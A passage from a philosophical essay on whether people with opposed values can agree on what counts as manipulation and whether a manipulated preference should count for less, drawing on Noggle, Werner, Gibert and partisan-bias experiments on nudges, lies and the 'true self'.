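A moralised definition counts an influence as manipulation only if it is wrong. If manipulation means "wrongful influence other than coercion", for example, nobody can identify it before deciding what is wrong. The philosopher Allen Wood argued against such definitions. He thought moral argument should point to objective facts that give us good reasons to condemn or approve of something, and that words such as "manipulation" and "coercion" are more useful when they refer to those facts. His example of a moralised definition is "murder" defined as wrongful homicide. On that definition, calling a killing murder does nothing to show that it was wrong, because the speaker has to establish that before using the word.

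Most philosophers share Wood's preference, according to the encyclopedia. It also describes a case that is awkward for moralised definitions, in which an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb in a city. He seems both to have manipulated her and to have been justified, which a moralised definition doesn't allow.

Wood's advice does not answer the circularity objection by itself, because a definition can leave out wrongness and still depend on values. "Causing guilt that is out of proportion" leaves open whether causing such guilt is wrong, and an interrogator might be right to do it. But judging whether Tom's guilt is out of proportion requires a view about what he did. Besides a non-moralised definition, a value-neutral test needs facts that both Ruth and the vegan can recognise, such as the fact that someone lied.

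*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) instead gives an openly normative account, on which manipulated behaviour is behaviour that an injustice explains. Unlike Klenk's definition of manipulative action, this account addresses what happened to the target. But people have to agree on what counts as an injustice to apply it, so it doesn't help those who hoped to avoid normative questions.

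### Whose standard of fault?

Another way to escape the circle is to keep the word "faulty" but specify which standard decides what is faulty. Werner reports that Noggle considered three candidates in 1996: an objective standard, the target's own standard and the influencer's. Noggle doubted that there was an objective standard for emotions, since reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance. He rejected the target's standard because an influencer often doesn't know it, and so could not know whether she was manipulating anyone. He therefore chose the influencer's standard, which Claudia Mills's definition also uses.

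Suppose Tom's friend is a zealot who believes that eating meat is as bad as murder and wants him to feel accordingly. A salesman for a vegan meal delivery company sees nothing wrong with eating meat, but he shows Tom the same footage and says the same words because people who feel guilty subscribe. By the influencer's standard, the salesman manipulates Tom and the zealot does not. We can reach both verdicts without deciding whether eating meat is wrong, and Ruth and the zealot could agree on them. So this version of the trickery account does avoid the circle.

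Judging influence by the influencer's own ideals also has odd results. Noggle accepted that a racist who sincerely tries to spread racial fear does not act manipulatively, because the racist thinks the fear is appropriate. Werner imagines a racist school principal who speaks to a pupil from an oppressed group in a way designed to frighten her and stop her thinking clearly. The principal believes that unthinking submission is her ideal state, so this standard does not count what he does as manipulation. Werner's most extreme character, Egon, believes that other people are in their ideal condition whenever they serve his interests, so by this standard he can lie to them and flatter them into serving him without manipulating them. Werner argues that the standard would also count the principal's decency as manipulation if professional habit led him to treat the pupil with respect for once, because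 he would be moving her away from what he considers ideal.

Jason Hanna and others prefer an objective standard. Hanna holds that at least some manipulation consists in deliberately using non-rational means that in fact make the target's deliberation worse, whatever the influencer believes. This gives the right answer about the principal. Assuming that the footage works by non-rational means, it also treats the zealot and the salesman alike, because they did the same thing to Tom. Neither manipulated him if eating meat is gravely wrong, since his guilt was then fitting, but both did if it is harmless, regardless of the salesman's cynicism or the zealot's sincerity. Werner finds it counterintuitive that one person could manipulate another by moving him towards attitudes that both believe to be ideal, perhaps after serious reflection. The larger difficulty for the filter proposal is that the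 objective standard can't determine whether Tom was manipulated until someone has settled whether eating meat is wrong.

The filter therefore faces a trade-off. People with opposed values can agree on whether someone acted manipulatively by the influencer's standard, but that judgement is about the influencer. The objective standard concerns the state Tom ended up in, but only someone who has already taken a side can apply it. In 2018 Noggle suggested using the influencer's standard to decide whether a person is guilty of acting manipulatively, and an objective one for questions of public policy, such as whether doctors should use nudges. An assistant deciding how much weight to give Tom's preference is not blaming anybody, so it would seem to need the objective standard, which it cannot apply neutrally.

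The influencer's standard also makes manipulation difficult to detect in other people, as Noggle admitted. He hoped that people would examine their own intentions, but Tom's assistant can't examine the salesman's. Werner also doubts that the standard is as neutral as it looks, because applying it requires us to identify which of the influencer's beliefs are about what is good for the target. The principal's belief about what is "good for" his pupil may really be about his own power, and we can't tell without considering whether it is a remotely plausible view of her good. Werner compares this to a book that claims to be a biography of David Hume but resembles the life of Aretha Franklin, where at some point we stop accepting the author's claim about whose life it describes.

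The target's standard may look better for an assistant than it did to Noggle, because an assistant may know its user's values well. But moral persuasion often aims to change a person's standard. If Tom initially thought that meat was harmless, his guilt was faulty by his own standard when he first felt it, but fitting a week later, once he had changed his mind. We would have to say which of these judgments counts. Werner also mentions a kind of exploitation in which someone takes advantage of a person who is already irrationally prone to guilt. The target's standard misses this, because by her own standard she deserves all the guilt she feels.

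Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage of "manipulation" is inconsistent about whose standard counts, so studying the word more closely may not help.

### Judging the method

The difficulty so far comes from having to evaluate the emotion or desire that an influence produces. Under the hidden-influence account, we look only at how the influence works. Ruth and the vegan can judge whether Tom knew what was affecting him, or could easily have found out, without mentioning meat. But the account misses open manipulation such as nagging and guilt trips. Its verdict in the case they disagree about is neutral only because, under this account, no open appeal to guilt is manipulation, however unfair it is.

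Keith Dowding's demand that speakers be sincere is also about method. He and Alexandra Oprea relaxed it in 2024 into two conditions, which an influence must meet to be free of manipulation:

- The speaker must think that the reasons she gives really do support her conclusion. They need not be decisive for her, so a recovering alcoholic can honestly recommend a local brewery.
- She must intend to give true and relevant information, and must not hide anything that bears on her intentions.

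These conditions can deal with the case of James, who gave his cousin sincere arguments for atheism in order to inherit from him. James thought the arguments were good reasons to doubt God's existence, but he didn't think they were good reasons for suicide, so he fails the first condition. Neither condition requires that the reasons actually be good. A person who repeats a false rumour because she believes it isn't manipulating anyone, though whoever invented it may have manipulated everybody who heard it.

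Many influences, such as the order of dishes on a counter, offer no reasons. Dowding and Oprea count these as manipulative to some degree unless the people responsible explain them. They estimate the degree with a hypothetical disclosure test, in which the influencer truthfully tells the target what she did and why. The more this would embarrass her, the more manipulative the influence. We can also consider whether the target would feel manipulated on hearing it.

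Suppose the manager of the canteen where Tom works puts the lentil stew at the front and the beef at the back. She could disclose her reason on a sign that says something like, "We put the stew first because people tend to take what they see first, and we would like you to eat less meat." If she had instead sold the front position to the highest bidder among her suppliers, she would probably prefer not to disclose it. The test distinguishes the two arrangements without requiring an opinion about beef.

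The target's reaction is less neutral. Dowding and Oprea expect that people who agree with the influencer's reasons will not feel manipulated and that people who disagree will. The vegan would be pleased with the sign and Ruth would resent it, so the same counter would be more manipulative for Ruth than for the vegan. That may be a fair measure of how much each has to complain about, but it brings back the disagreement about meat. Embarrassment is also unreliable, because the zealot would not be embarrassed by anything she did for the animals, and a hardened salesman might not be embarrassed by anything.

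The imagined disclosure is more useful than the blush. Whatever Ruth thinks of the manager's motives, we can ask whether she would have taken the stew if she had read the sign first. Her own values determine the answer, and we don't have to judge them.

The honesty condition also contains the word "relevant", which people with different values will apply differently. Dowding and Oprea suggest that a speaker should consider what she would want to know if she were making the decision herself. If Ruth recommended a butcher to a neighbour, she might honestly leave out the slaughterhouse because she would not want to hear about it. The vegan would consider that a glaring omission.

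### Moving the question to rights

Sophie Gibert proposes that we stop looking for a wrong that is special to manipulation. On her "Reductive View", manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right of the target's, specifically a right against interference. She rejects the view that we can explain what is wrong with wrongful manipulation in non-moral terms. Most philosophers hold that view and usually point to what manipulation does to the target's reasoning, she writes in the opening of her article, which the German social-science website Soziopolis reprints in *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023).

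Gibert's argument depends on examples in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse without, in her view, wronging them. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, describes several. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the ties, so that the ties will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts her opponent for playing safe, so that he will take bad risks. A negotiator persuades a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. If none of these people wronged their targets, worsening someone's reasoning can't be what makes manipulation wrong. Gibert concludes that we can set aside disputes about the definition and directly consider which rights people have.

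This would suit the filter proposal if people who disagree about what is worth wanting could still agree about rights. They would need to know only whether Tom had a right that his friend not try to make him feel guilty about meat, not whether that guilt is fitting.

According to the encyclopedia, Gibert has to show that every clearly wrongful case of manipulation infringes a right, and she needs independent grounds for believing in those rights, or her explanation will be ad hoc. Parmer thinks she lacks such grounds in one of her own examples. Molly and Sue are interested in the same man, who is not tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue wouldn't want him. Gibert says this is wrong because the man has a right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert can't simply assume this right while denying a right not to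 be manipulated. She would need a theory of interference rights that separates the two, and she doesn't offer one.

Parmer also questions Gibert's examples. People do argue about whether trash talk and sales tricks are acceptable, so Gibert can't assume that they wrong nobody. Where they are acceptable, the conventions of a competition may explain why. The police will owe the hostage taker no apology for locking him up, but locking people up is still wrong by default. This last reply seems right, because manipulating him could be permissible even if manipulation needs justification.

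Massimo Renzo, another of Gibert's critics, thinks manipulation does involve a distinctive wrong. In his view, a manipulator uses the target as a means in a special way, by making her own reasoning serve his ends. Even if he acts for her benefit, he is still imposing his end on her. If Renzo is right, a list of other rights will leave out something important. But he explains this misuse as interference with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, which again raises the question of what reasons Tom has.

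Even if Gibert can answer her critics, her view would only move the disagreement from manipulation to our rights against interference. As Parmer says, it is not clear why that debate should be easier. Ruth may hold that Tom has a right to eat his dinner in peace. The vegan may reply that animals have rights too, and that nobody has a right to stay comfortable while violating them. They would probably agree that Tom has a right not to be lied to, which is some progress. But they would still disagree about making him feel guilty, because they disagree about animals.

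### Inferring manipulation from the choice

*Phishing for Phools*, a 2015 book by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, describes a number of advertising and sales practices as manipulative. According to the encyclopedia, the writer Sarah Skwire objected that Akerlof and Shiller had inferred manipulation from consumer choices they considered too irrational for anyone to make without being under someone's influence. She called this "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer" than Akerlof and Shiller and of a lower class. The encyclopedia does not say whether she was fair to them, but it agrees that it would be unjust to use the idea of manipulation to dismiss the choices of people whose values we do not share or whose situation we do not understand.

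People can easily infer manipulation from a preference they find strange. Ruth can reason that nobody would freely give a tenth of his income to a climate campaign, so someone must have manipulated Tom. Tom can reason the same way about the missions. Both conclusions rest entirely on judgements about what is worth wanting, though they sound like findings about influence. An assistant that reasoned this way would discount any preference its designers found strange.

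We can accept Skwire's warning and still suspect manipulation among people with less money or power. The encyclopedia points out that financial and emotional desperation may make people more vulnerable to pressure. An unexpected choice can be a reason to look for manipulation, but the evidence for it has to come from what somebody did to the person, not from how odd her choice appears.

### A value-neutral core

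There are still several things that Ruth, Tom and the vegan could establish about an influence without agreeing about meat, missions or the climate:

- Someone knowingly told a person something false about a matter of fact that she herself considers important to her decision.
- Someone hid from her that an influence was at work, or what it was for, when she would have wanted to know.
- Someone set out to stop her thinking clearly, as the principal did with his pupil.
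- Someone got her to act against what she herself judged best at the time.

These are facts about what the influencer did or about the target's own judgement, so the circularity objection does not apply to them, though they can still be hard to find out. The film that exaggerated what a gift pays for falls within this core, as would a vegan campaign that faked its footage.

To treat these facts as a mark against an influence, people still have to share some values, such as the view that deceiving or confusing someone is a bad way to change what she wants. But this is meta-level agreement, and it is compatible with many views of what is good. *Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) gives two different grounds for it. On Kantian grounds, manipulation is wrong because it insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency. On welfarist grounds, which concern how well people's lives go, it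 is wrong because it replaces the choices of people who are likely to know their own situation with those of outsiders who know less. According to the paper's summary, Kantians and welfarists "should be prepared to agree" that manipulation is wrong. Their agreement is less secure when the outsider does know better. If a doctor tricks a patient into taking a drug that will save his life, the welfarist objection becomes much weaker, but the Kantian one does not.

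The core doesn't support calling what Tom's friend did manipulation, even if Ruth thinks his guilt is absurdly out of proportion. His friend showed him genuine footage, hid nothing and gave him time to think, and he did what he then judged best. The same goes for a preacher who sincerely warns Ruth of damnation, however excessive Tom finds her fear. The core also leaves out true but selective accounts when the two sides disagree about which facts matter. It leaves out open pressure, such as shaming a member who gives too little, unless she yields against her own better judgement.

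## Do people with opposed values agree on which influences are manipulative?

People can accept the same neutral definition of manipulation and still disagree about which influences fit it. Ruth and Tom might both accept that nobody should hide an influence from the person it affects, but Ruth might notice hidden influence only in climate campaigns and Tom only in missionary appeals. Psychologists have run experiments on related questions, such as whether people judge a technique by the cause it serves and whether they call a lie a lie when their own side tells it. Most participants were American, and the opposed groups were mostly liberals and conservatives.

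### One method, two causes

Many governments use nudges, which steer people's behaviour without removing options or greatly changing incentives. A common nudge enrols employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. Worries about coercion came mostly from the left when David Cameron's government took up nudging in Britain, while scepticism came mostly from the right when Barack Obama's administration did so in the United States. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, suspected that people were judging the politicians and their goals rather than the method, and tested this in four experiments.

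In the first, 462 US adults each read about five nudges: automatic enrolment, prompting people to make a concrete plan, stressing losses rather than gains, asking for a public commitment, and telling people what others do. The researchers paired each nudge at random with an example of its use. Two examples had goals that liberals tend to like, getting poor people to take up food stamps and getting pupils into classes on safe sex. Two had goals that conservatives tend to like, getting rich people to claim tax breaks on capital gains and getting pupils into classes on intelligent design, the view that life is the work of a designer. The fifth had no political content. The researchers then told participants to put the example aside and rate the nudge "as a general approach to public policy".

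Participants did not manage to put it aside. Liberals rated the same nudge more favourably when the example had a liberal goal, and conservatives rated it more favourably when the goal was conservative. The second experiment used a single example, a real law encouraging automatic pension enrolment that both the Bush and Obama administrations had enforced. It varied only which of the two administrations participants read had enforced the law. The third and fourth experiments repeated the first design in a simpler form with policymakers. The table gives the estimated bias of respondents at the two ends of the political scale, in standard deviations of opinion about nudges. If opinions follow a bell curve, a bias of 0.62 would move someone from the middle to about the 73rd percentile, and a bias of 1 to the 84th.

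| Participants | What the researchers varied | Bias of the "very liberal" | Bias of the "very conservative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 462 US adults | Liberal or conservative goal, across five nudges | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 355 US adults | Obama or Bush administration | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 107 senior state and local officials | Food stamps or tax breaks | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 48 city mayors | Safe-sex or intelligent-design classes | 0.86 | 1.00 |

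The first experiment provides the best evidence, because a result that strong would turn up less than once in a thousand tries if there were no bias. For the second experiment the chance was 5 in a hundred, rising to 12 in a hundred when the researchers included 73 people who already knew about the law. For the mayors it was about 8 in a hundred. The larger numbers in the lower rows therefore don't establish that politicians are more biased than the public. But all four results are in the same direction, and neither side was consistently more biased.

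When Tannenbaum and colleagues described the nudges with no partisan goal or sponsor, the bias disappeared, and this result matters most for the filter proposal. The correlation between participants' politics and their opinions of nudges was 0.00 in the first experiment and −0.06 in the second, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Liberals and conservatives apparently did not disagree about the methods themselves. The researchers also mention surveys in several countries in which political ideology only weakly predicted support for nudges in general.

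Participants mostly liked the neutral nudges, so both sides generally approved of five fairly mild techniques. People can agree on that without agreeing where manipulation begins. The descriptions were neutral between left and right, but reactions to them still varied with how much people trust governments to steer them. The researchers measured libertarianism, for instance by asking whether governments should make laws to stop people from harming themselves, and more libertarian participants tended to like the neutral nudges less (a correlation of −0.22).

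The rating also combines manipulativeness with other judgments. Participants rated how much they supported and opposed each nudge, and how ethical, unethical, coercive and manipulative they found it. The researchers averaged the six answers into one index. The answers tended to rise and fall together, so the ratings of manipulativeness probably shifted with the rest, but we can't tell from the index by how much. A conservative who disliked food stamps may have marked the nudge down mainly under "support".

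Participants in these experiments judged whether governments should use a method, not whether a preference was corrupt. An employee whose firm enrols her in a pension by default may have no new preference, since she only left a form alone. Someone could consistently think that defaults are manipulative and that the people who stay enrolled really want a pension.

### What the abstract judgement leaves out

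Ruth and Tom's assistant always encounters methods of influence in specific material, such as a film about a mission hospital or a post about a flood. If people judge a method differently when they know the cause it serves, we have to decide which judgement the filter should follow.

There is a good case for the abstract judgement. The participants were explicitly told to ignore the example, so by the standard of the task they made a mistake in letting it sway them. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to judge automatic enrolment in general, so they substitute the easier question of what they think of food stamps. In line with this, when the nudges came with political examples, a participant's attitude to the goal predicted her rating better (a correlation of 0.30) than her libertarianism did (−0.10). The researchers recommend agreeing on general guidelines that do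 not depend on any particular policy, such as whether a nudge is transparent. They also suggest showing people uses of a method from across the political spectrum, so that they can notice when they are being inconsistent. Similarly, before Ruth judges the climate campaign's methods, the assistant could show her a missionary appeal that uses the same ones.

Describing an influence without naming its cause should work well for lies and concealment, because the description still contains everything that matters. For example, it is enough to say that the film-makers knew the figure was false. It works less well for guilt because of the circularity objection. Ruth and Tom may agree about guilt trips in general, but only until they hear what the guilt is about. So some people who agree in the neutral condition may do so only because they haven't been told the cause.

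Tannenbaum and colleagues also suspect that nudges may attract more partisan judgement than taxes or bans. People often don't notice a nudge working on them, which leaves critics free to suspect whoever is behind it of bad motives. If they are right, Ruth and Tom would be especially likely to see hidden influence selectively in practice, even though it is one of the influences they could most easily condemn in principle.

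### Agreement about lies

Lying is a simpler matter. *Actual and Perceived Partisan Bias in Judgments of Political Misinformation as Lies*, by Reins and Wiegmann, reports two preregistered experiments with a total of 1,040 American Democrats and Republicans. In the first, 400 people each read six stories in which an invented politician deceived an interviewer about a subject such as unemployment or taxes. Some participants read that he was a Democrat, others that he was a Republican. In some versions he stated a falsehood, and in others he said something literally true that suggested one, as Bill Clinton did when he said that there "is not" a sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky, which was true because the relationship had ended. Participants then rated how far they agreed that the politician had lied.

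Participants were slightly more lenient towards their own side, but on the whole they agreed that politicians of both parties had lied. They called misleading truths lies less readily than outright falsehoods, but they were not clearly more partisan about them, even though the ambiguity gave them room to excuse their own politicians. This is relevant to manipulation, which often consists of arranging true facts so that someone draws a false conclusion. It suggests that some vagueness in a concept does not by itself make people apply it along party lines.

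In the second experiment, 640 people also predicted how others would answer, and they greatly overestimated partisan bias. Democrats expected Republicans' ratings of the two parties' liars to differ by 1.5 standard deviations for outright lies and 2.4 for misleading truths. Republicans expected Democrats' ratings to differ by 1.1 and 1.6. The actual differences were small. Participants also overestimated their own party's bias, but by less.

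So Ruth and Tom may already share a standard for deception and apply it fairly evenly. But if each is convinced that the other would excuse any lie told for a good cause, neither has much reason to accept an assistant that relies on that standard. Reins and Wiegmann are hopeful that telling people how little biased their opponents are would correct this misperception. Correcting it is easier than removing a real bias.

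### Why lying may be easier to agree on than manipulation

The two sets of experiments differ in more than whether they studied lying or manipulation, so they don't establish that people agree about the first and disagree about the second. Tannenbaum and colleagues used divisive goals and, in one experiment, two famous presidents. Reins and Wiegmann chose neutral topics and unnamed politicians, and they warn that abortion, immigration or climate change might have produced different results. Participants also had different tasks, since those in the lying experiments classified what happened ("Did he lie?") and those in the manipulation experiments approved or disapproved of it ("Do you support this?").

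That last difference seems to matter a great deal, because partisanship returns when people judge whether a falsehood was acceptable. In *Who Sees Which Political Falsehoods as More Acceptable and Why*, Galak and Critcher showed Americans news reports that a politician had said something untrue. Some participants defended their own party's politicians by dismissing the report as fake news or assuming an honest mistake. But even with those excuses taken into account, both Republicans and Democrats found their own party's falsehoods more acceptable. This leniency was greatest for falsehoods that advanced the party's programme, and weaker for stories that politicians made up about their own past and for falsehoods meant to stop eligible people from voting. Galak and Critcher suggest that a falsehood told to advance the programme shows a politician's loyalty, so his own side can trust him even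 if people in general can't.

The filter does not need Ruth and Tom to agree about whether a lie was excusable. Ruth may think the film-makers did a small wrong for a great good, while Tom thinks they are crooks. They can still agree that the film-makers said something they knew to be false and that Ruth gave money because she believed it. If the assistant discounts her preference, it does so because of what happened to her, not because of how much blame the film-makers deserve. The filter needs agreement about classification, which is the kind that Reins and Wiegmann found.

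"Manipulation" is harder to use in this purely classifying way. Most people accept that whether someone lied depends only on what he said and what he believed. No such pair of facts determines whether a default or a guilt trip is manipulative. Calling something manipulative is also usually a complaint, so a person who approves of an influence has a motive to call it something else. An experimenter could reduce this problem by asking about the components of manipulation instead, such as whether the influencer concealed anything.

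The agreement about lying also has a weakness, because Reins and Wiegmann gave participants the facts, and outside a laboratory people often dispute the facts. *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, describes a "robust and pervasive" partisan bias, in which people too readily accept information that supports their identity and reject information that opposes it. Researchers disagree about whether people are protecting their identity or the two sides simply know different things. If Ruth and Tom know different things, a fact-check that both can read should bring them closer together, but if they are protecting an identity, each may reject the fact-checker. In either case, the assistant would do better to check the film's claim against the hospital's accounts than to ask Ruth's friends and Tom's friends whether it is true.

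### Finding one's own values in other people

Someone who says that a preference is not really Ruth's relies on some picture of who Ruth really is. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) investigated where people get that picture, and found that they tend to believe everyone has a "true self" deep down and that this true self is good. But observers use their own standards of goodness, which is a problem for the filter proposal.

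The two relevant studies had 130 and 201 participants. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both with 803 Americans. In the first study, participants read about people who had changed for the better, for the worse or in a neutral way, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. They then rated how far each person was now being true to the deepest part of himself or herself. In the replication, the average rating on a nine-point scale was 6.8 for changes for the better, 5.7 for neutral changes and 5.2 for changes for the worse.

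Participants also chose whether each change came from the true self or from the "surface self", which the researchers described as what the person had "learned from society or others". Of those who read about a change for the better involving alcoholism, 65% attributed it to the true self. Of those who read about a change for the worse, 35% did, and most of the others attributed it to the surface self. The evidence is mixed on whether people habitually attribute bad changes to outside influence. These choices suggest that they do, but the results were different when Lee and Feldman asked for separate ratings of the two selves. Participants attributed bad changes less to the true self than good ones, but attributed both about equally to the surface self (47.4 out of 100 for good changes and 47.6 for bad).

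The second study brought in politics, and two of its cases come close to Ruth and Tom. In one, an atheist becomes religious. In another, someone who denied global warming starts to support the environment. There were eight such changes, four in a conservative direction and four in a liberal one. Participants rated how far they agreed that something deep within the person had always been calling for the change, and that the true self had then emerged. These are the average ratings from the repetition:

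| | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

So each side saw more of the true self in people who had moved towards it. The effect was much stronger than in the original study. In Lee and Feldman's replication, the match between the observer's politics and the direction of the change accounted for 35% of the variation that other factors left unexplained, compared with about 4% in the original. Part of the reason may be that Lee and Feldman let participants call themselves independent, whereas participants in the original study had to choose between "liberal" and "conservative".

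A third study by Newman and colleagues described a man who believed homosexuality was wrong but wanted to sleep with other men. Liberals were more likely to see the desire as part of his true self, and conservatives were more likely to see the belief that way. They could disagree about this while agreeing on everything that had happened to him. If someone had set out to strengthen his belief, a liberal might say that person had corrupted him, while a conservative might say that person had helped him become himself.

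These results are the strongest evidence against the filter proposal in the psychological literature, but they have limits. The gap is a difference of degree, a little over one point on a nine-point scale. Liberals rated the conservative changes near the middle of the scale, so they were lukewarm about the idea that a convert had found her true self but did not reject it. The stories also did not mention anyone influencing the person who changed. If they had included evidence of a lie, participants might have considered it and relied less on their own values.

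The bias may also affect a fairly neutral test of manipulation, which is whether someone got a person to act against her own better judgement. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2015) builds on earlier findings that observers' moral views affect whether they think a person has shown weakness of will, and even what they think she values. Suppose Ruth's cousin is torn between going to church and staying at home, then gives in to her friends and stays at home. Ruth may see weakness under pressure, while Tom may see her finally doing what she wanted. The test is neutral if the cousin applies it to herself, but much less so when onlookers apply it for her. An AI system that learned from onlookers' ratings would pick up their bias.

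### What makes a manipulated person seem less free

Other experiments have examined which features of manipulation people respond to. They grew out of the philosophical debate about free will, so most of their examples are extreme, such as reprogramming someone's mind by indoctrination. Most people say the victim is not free. Some philosophers explain this by saying that she is not the ultimate source of her values. Others say that manipulation has damaged her ability to think and decide.

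Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, found support for the second explanation in two studies of ordinary people. Participants tended to judge the victim unfree to the extent that they thought manipulation had impaired her, either by corrupting her information, for instance by keeping contrary opinions from her, or by making her act out of line with her "deep self", her underlying values. This finding is a correlation, and some participants may have decided first that the victim was unfree and then inferred the impairment. But it suggests that people do not see outside influence in itself as a threat to freedom. That helps the filter proposal, because every preference has outside causes.

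Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested the features of manipulation one at a time. Each of their seven experiments used versions of the same six stories. In one, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, so he jumps up and knocks over the table, which kills a man, as the tourist had planned. In a version without a manipulator, a pigeon drops a nut, hot coffee splashes the businessman, and he chooses to kill rather than be scalded. Participants (480 in the first experiment) rated how responsible, free and blameworthy the businessman was.

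People judged the businessman less responsible when a manipulator was involved. Later experiments varied whether the first person in the chain acted by accident or on purpose, whether he foresaw and intended what the second person would do, and whether he got his way by altering the second person's surroundings or by bypassing that person's thinking. Several of these features made some difference, but the results suggest that bypassing made the most. Bypassing may well be what ordinary people find most excusing, even though few philosophers would now define manipulation as literally bypassing reason. Everyday guilt trips and moving films don't bypass anyone's thinking in this way, so we should be careful about applying a result about drugged coffee to them.

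Neither Sripada nor Murray and Lombrozo set out to compare people with opposed values. Sripada's finding and the work on the true self together suggest a prediction, though on the published evidence it is still a guess. Ruth and Tom should largely agree on whether a person's information was corrupt, because that depends on facts about what somebody told her or hid from her. But they should disagree on whether her choice fits her deep self, because each will tend to find his or her own values there. A filter based only on information would then attract more agreement than one based on authenticity, even though authenticity is closer to what most people care about.

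People also differ in how readily they suspect manipulation. Khon, Johnson and Hang report in *Lay Theories of Manipulation* that consumers with a stronger urge to make sense of events notice persuasion where it exists, but also see it where there is none. They also believe marketing tricks are more effective than other people do. But people who were better at making sense of events raised fewer false alarms. So if Tom complains of being manipulated and Ruth never does, the difference may lie in their temperaments. An assistant that discounted preferences whenever a user felt manipulated would overrule suspicious people more often than trusting ones, who may need the protection more.

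### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have asked people with opposed values which influences corrupt the preferences they produce. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) cites Osman and Bechlivanidis's studies as the only ones that explicitly address how ordinary people understand manipulation, and lists as an open question whether political factors affect where people draw the line. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports how 1,800 people in the United States and Britain reacted to ways political campaigns might approach voters. Participants rated the statement "This campaign approach feels manipulative", among others. But as in the experiments on nudges, their answers went into a wider acceptability score, which averaged 3.63 out of 7, just below the midpoint. That score can't distinguish people who felt manipulated from people who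 disapproved for some other reason.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could recruit groups who really disagree, such as committed churchgoers and climate activists, preferably in several countries, since the contest between American liberals and conservatives covers only a small part of human disagreement. Each participant would read about a donor who began to give more after a single influence. The researchers would vary the influence at random:

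- a claim about what gifts achieve that the fundraisers knew to be false
- a feed that put fundraising posts near the top without telling her
- friends who openly shamed her for giving too little
- an accurate and very moving film
- a plain leaflet of relevant facts.

The cause would also vary between a mission, a climate campaign and an unnamed charity. The leaflet is meant to identify people who see manipulation everywhere. Half the participants would learn what the influencer knew and intended, and the other half would have to work it out, as people usually do.

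The questions would have to stay separate, because averaging them made the existing results hard to use. Participants would judge whether the influence manipulated her, whether it was wrong to use it, whether her wish to give is now less her own, and whether an assistant that manages her money should give that wish less weight. Someone could answer yes to the first and no to the last, and the filter proposal depends on the last. Participants would also predict how the opposing group would answer, which would help show whether the mistrust that Reins and Wiegmann found extends beyond lies.

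The researchers would compare how much the ratings depend on the method with how much they depend on the cause. Suppose both groups, asked on a seven-point scale whether the donor's wish should count for less, rate the false claim at about 6 and the leaflet at about 2, and changing the cause moves either rating by only half a point. The gap between the methods would then be eight times the effect of the cause, and the claim that opposed groups can agree would hold for lies. If the same people rated open shaming at 5 when it served the other side and 3 when it served their own, the claim would fail for shaming. The existing evidence makes such a split result more likely than general agreement or general disagreement. Finally, the researchers could show each participant the mirror image of her own case, with the same method used for the other cause, and let her change her answers. If Ruth and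 Tom moved closer together after seeing both cases, some of their disagreement was only inconsistency. The disagreement that remained would better measure how far their values divide them over manipulation.

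## Does a manipulated origin make a preference one to disregard?

Suppose Ruth and Tom agree that the misleading film manipulated her. The assistant still has to decide how to treat her wish to give a tenth of her income to the missions. The claim that her wish should count for less needs its own argument, because the claim that the film-makers wronged her is only about the film-makers.

One of the two claims can be true without the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and makes her better at examining her own life. Suppose he told her, falsely, that she needed the class to graduate, and three years later she loves the subject and wants to teach it. She has every right to be angry with him, but an AI system planning her studies would only make things worse for her if it gave her love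 of the subject less weight because of the lie. Conversely, if a friend had repeated the film's false figure to Ruth because he believed it, he would not have manipulated her, but her wish to give would rest on the same mistake.

Philosophers mostly discuss the authority of a preference in terms of autonomy, or governing oneself, and ask when a desire is a person's own. On structural views, the answer depends on how the desire now fits with the rest of her mind, while on historical views it also depends on how she came to have it.

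### Present endorsement

The best-known structural view is Harry Frankfurt's. He pointed out that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to be moved by that craving. For Frankfurt, a desire is a person's own if she wholeheartedly wants it to be the one that moves her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes related views that require the desire to agree with her judgement of what is worth doing, or with her long-term plans. On the strictest of these views, it doesn't matter where her higher-order attitudes came from or whether they are sensible, so an addict who can't resist a drug still governs himself if he doesn't object to his addiction.

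This would suit an assistant that never saw the film, because it could ask Ruth whether she wants to be moved by her wish to give, without needing an opinion about missions. The view also gives the right answer about the student, who is glad that she loves her subject.

But a person's judgements about her desires can be just as tainted as the desires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) points out. If we check those judgements against still higher ones, the higher ones need checking too, and so on. Frankfurt later tried to stop this regress by saying that a person need only be satisfied with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness about them or resistance to them.

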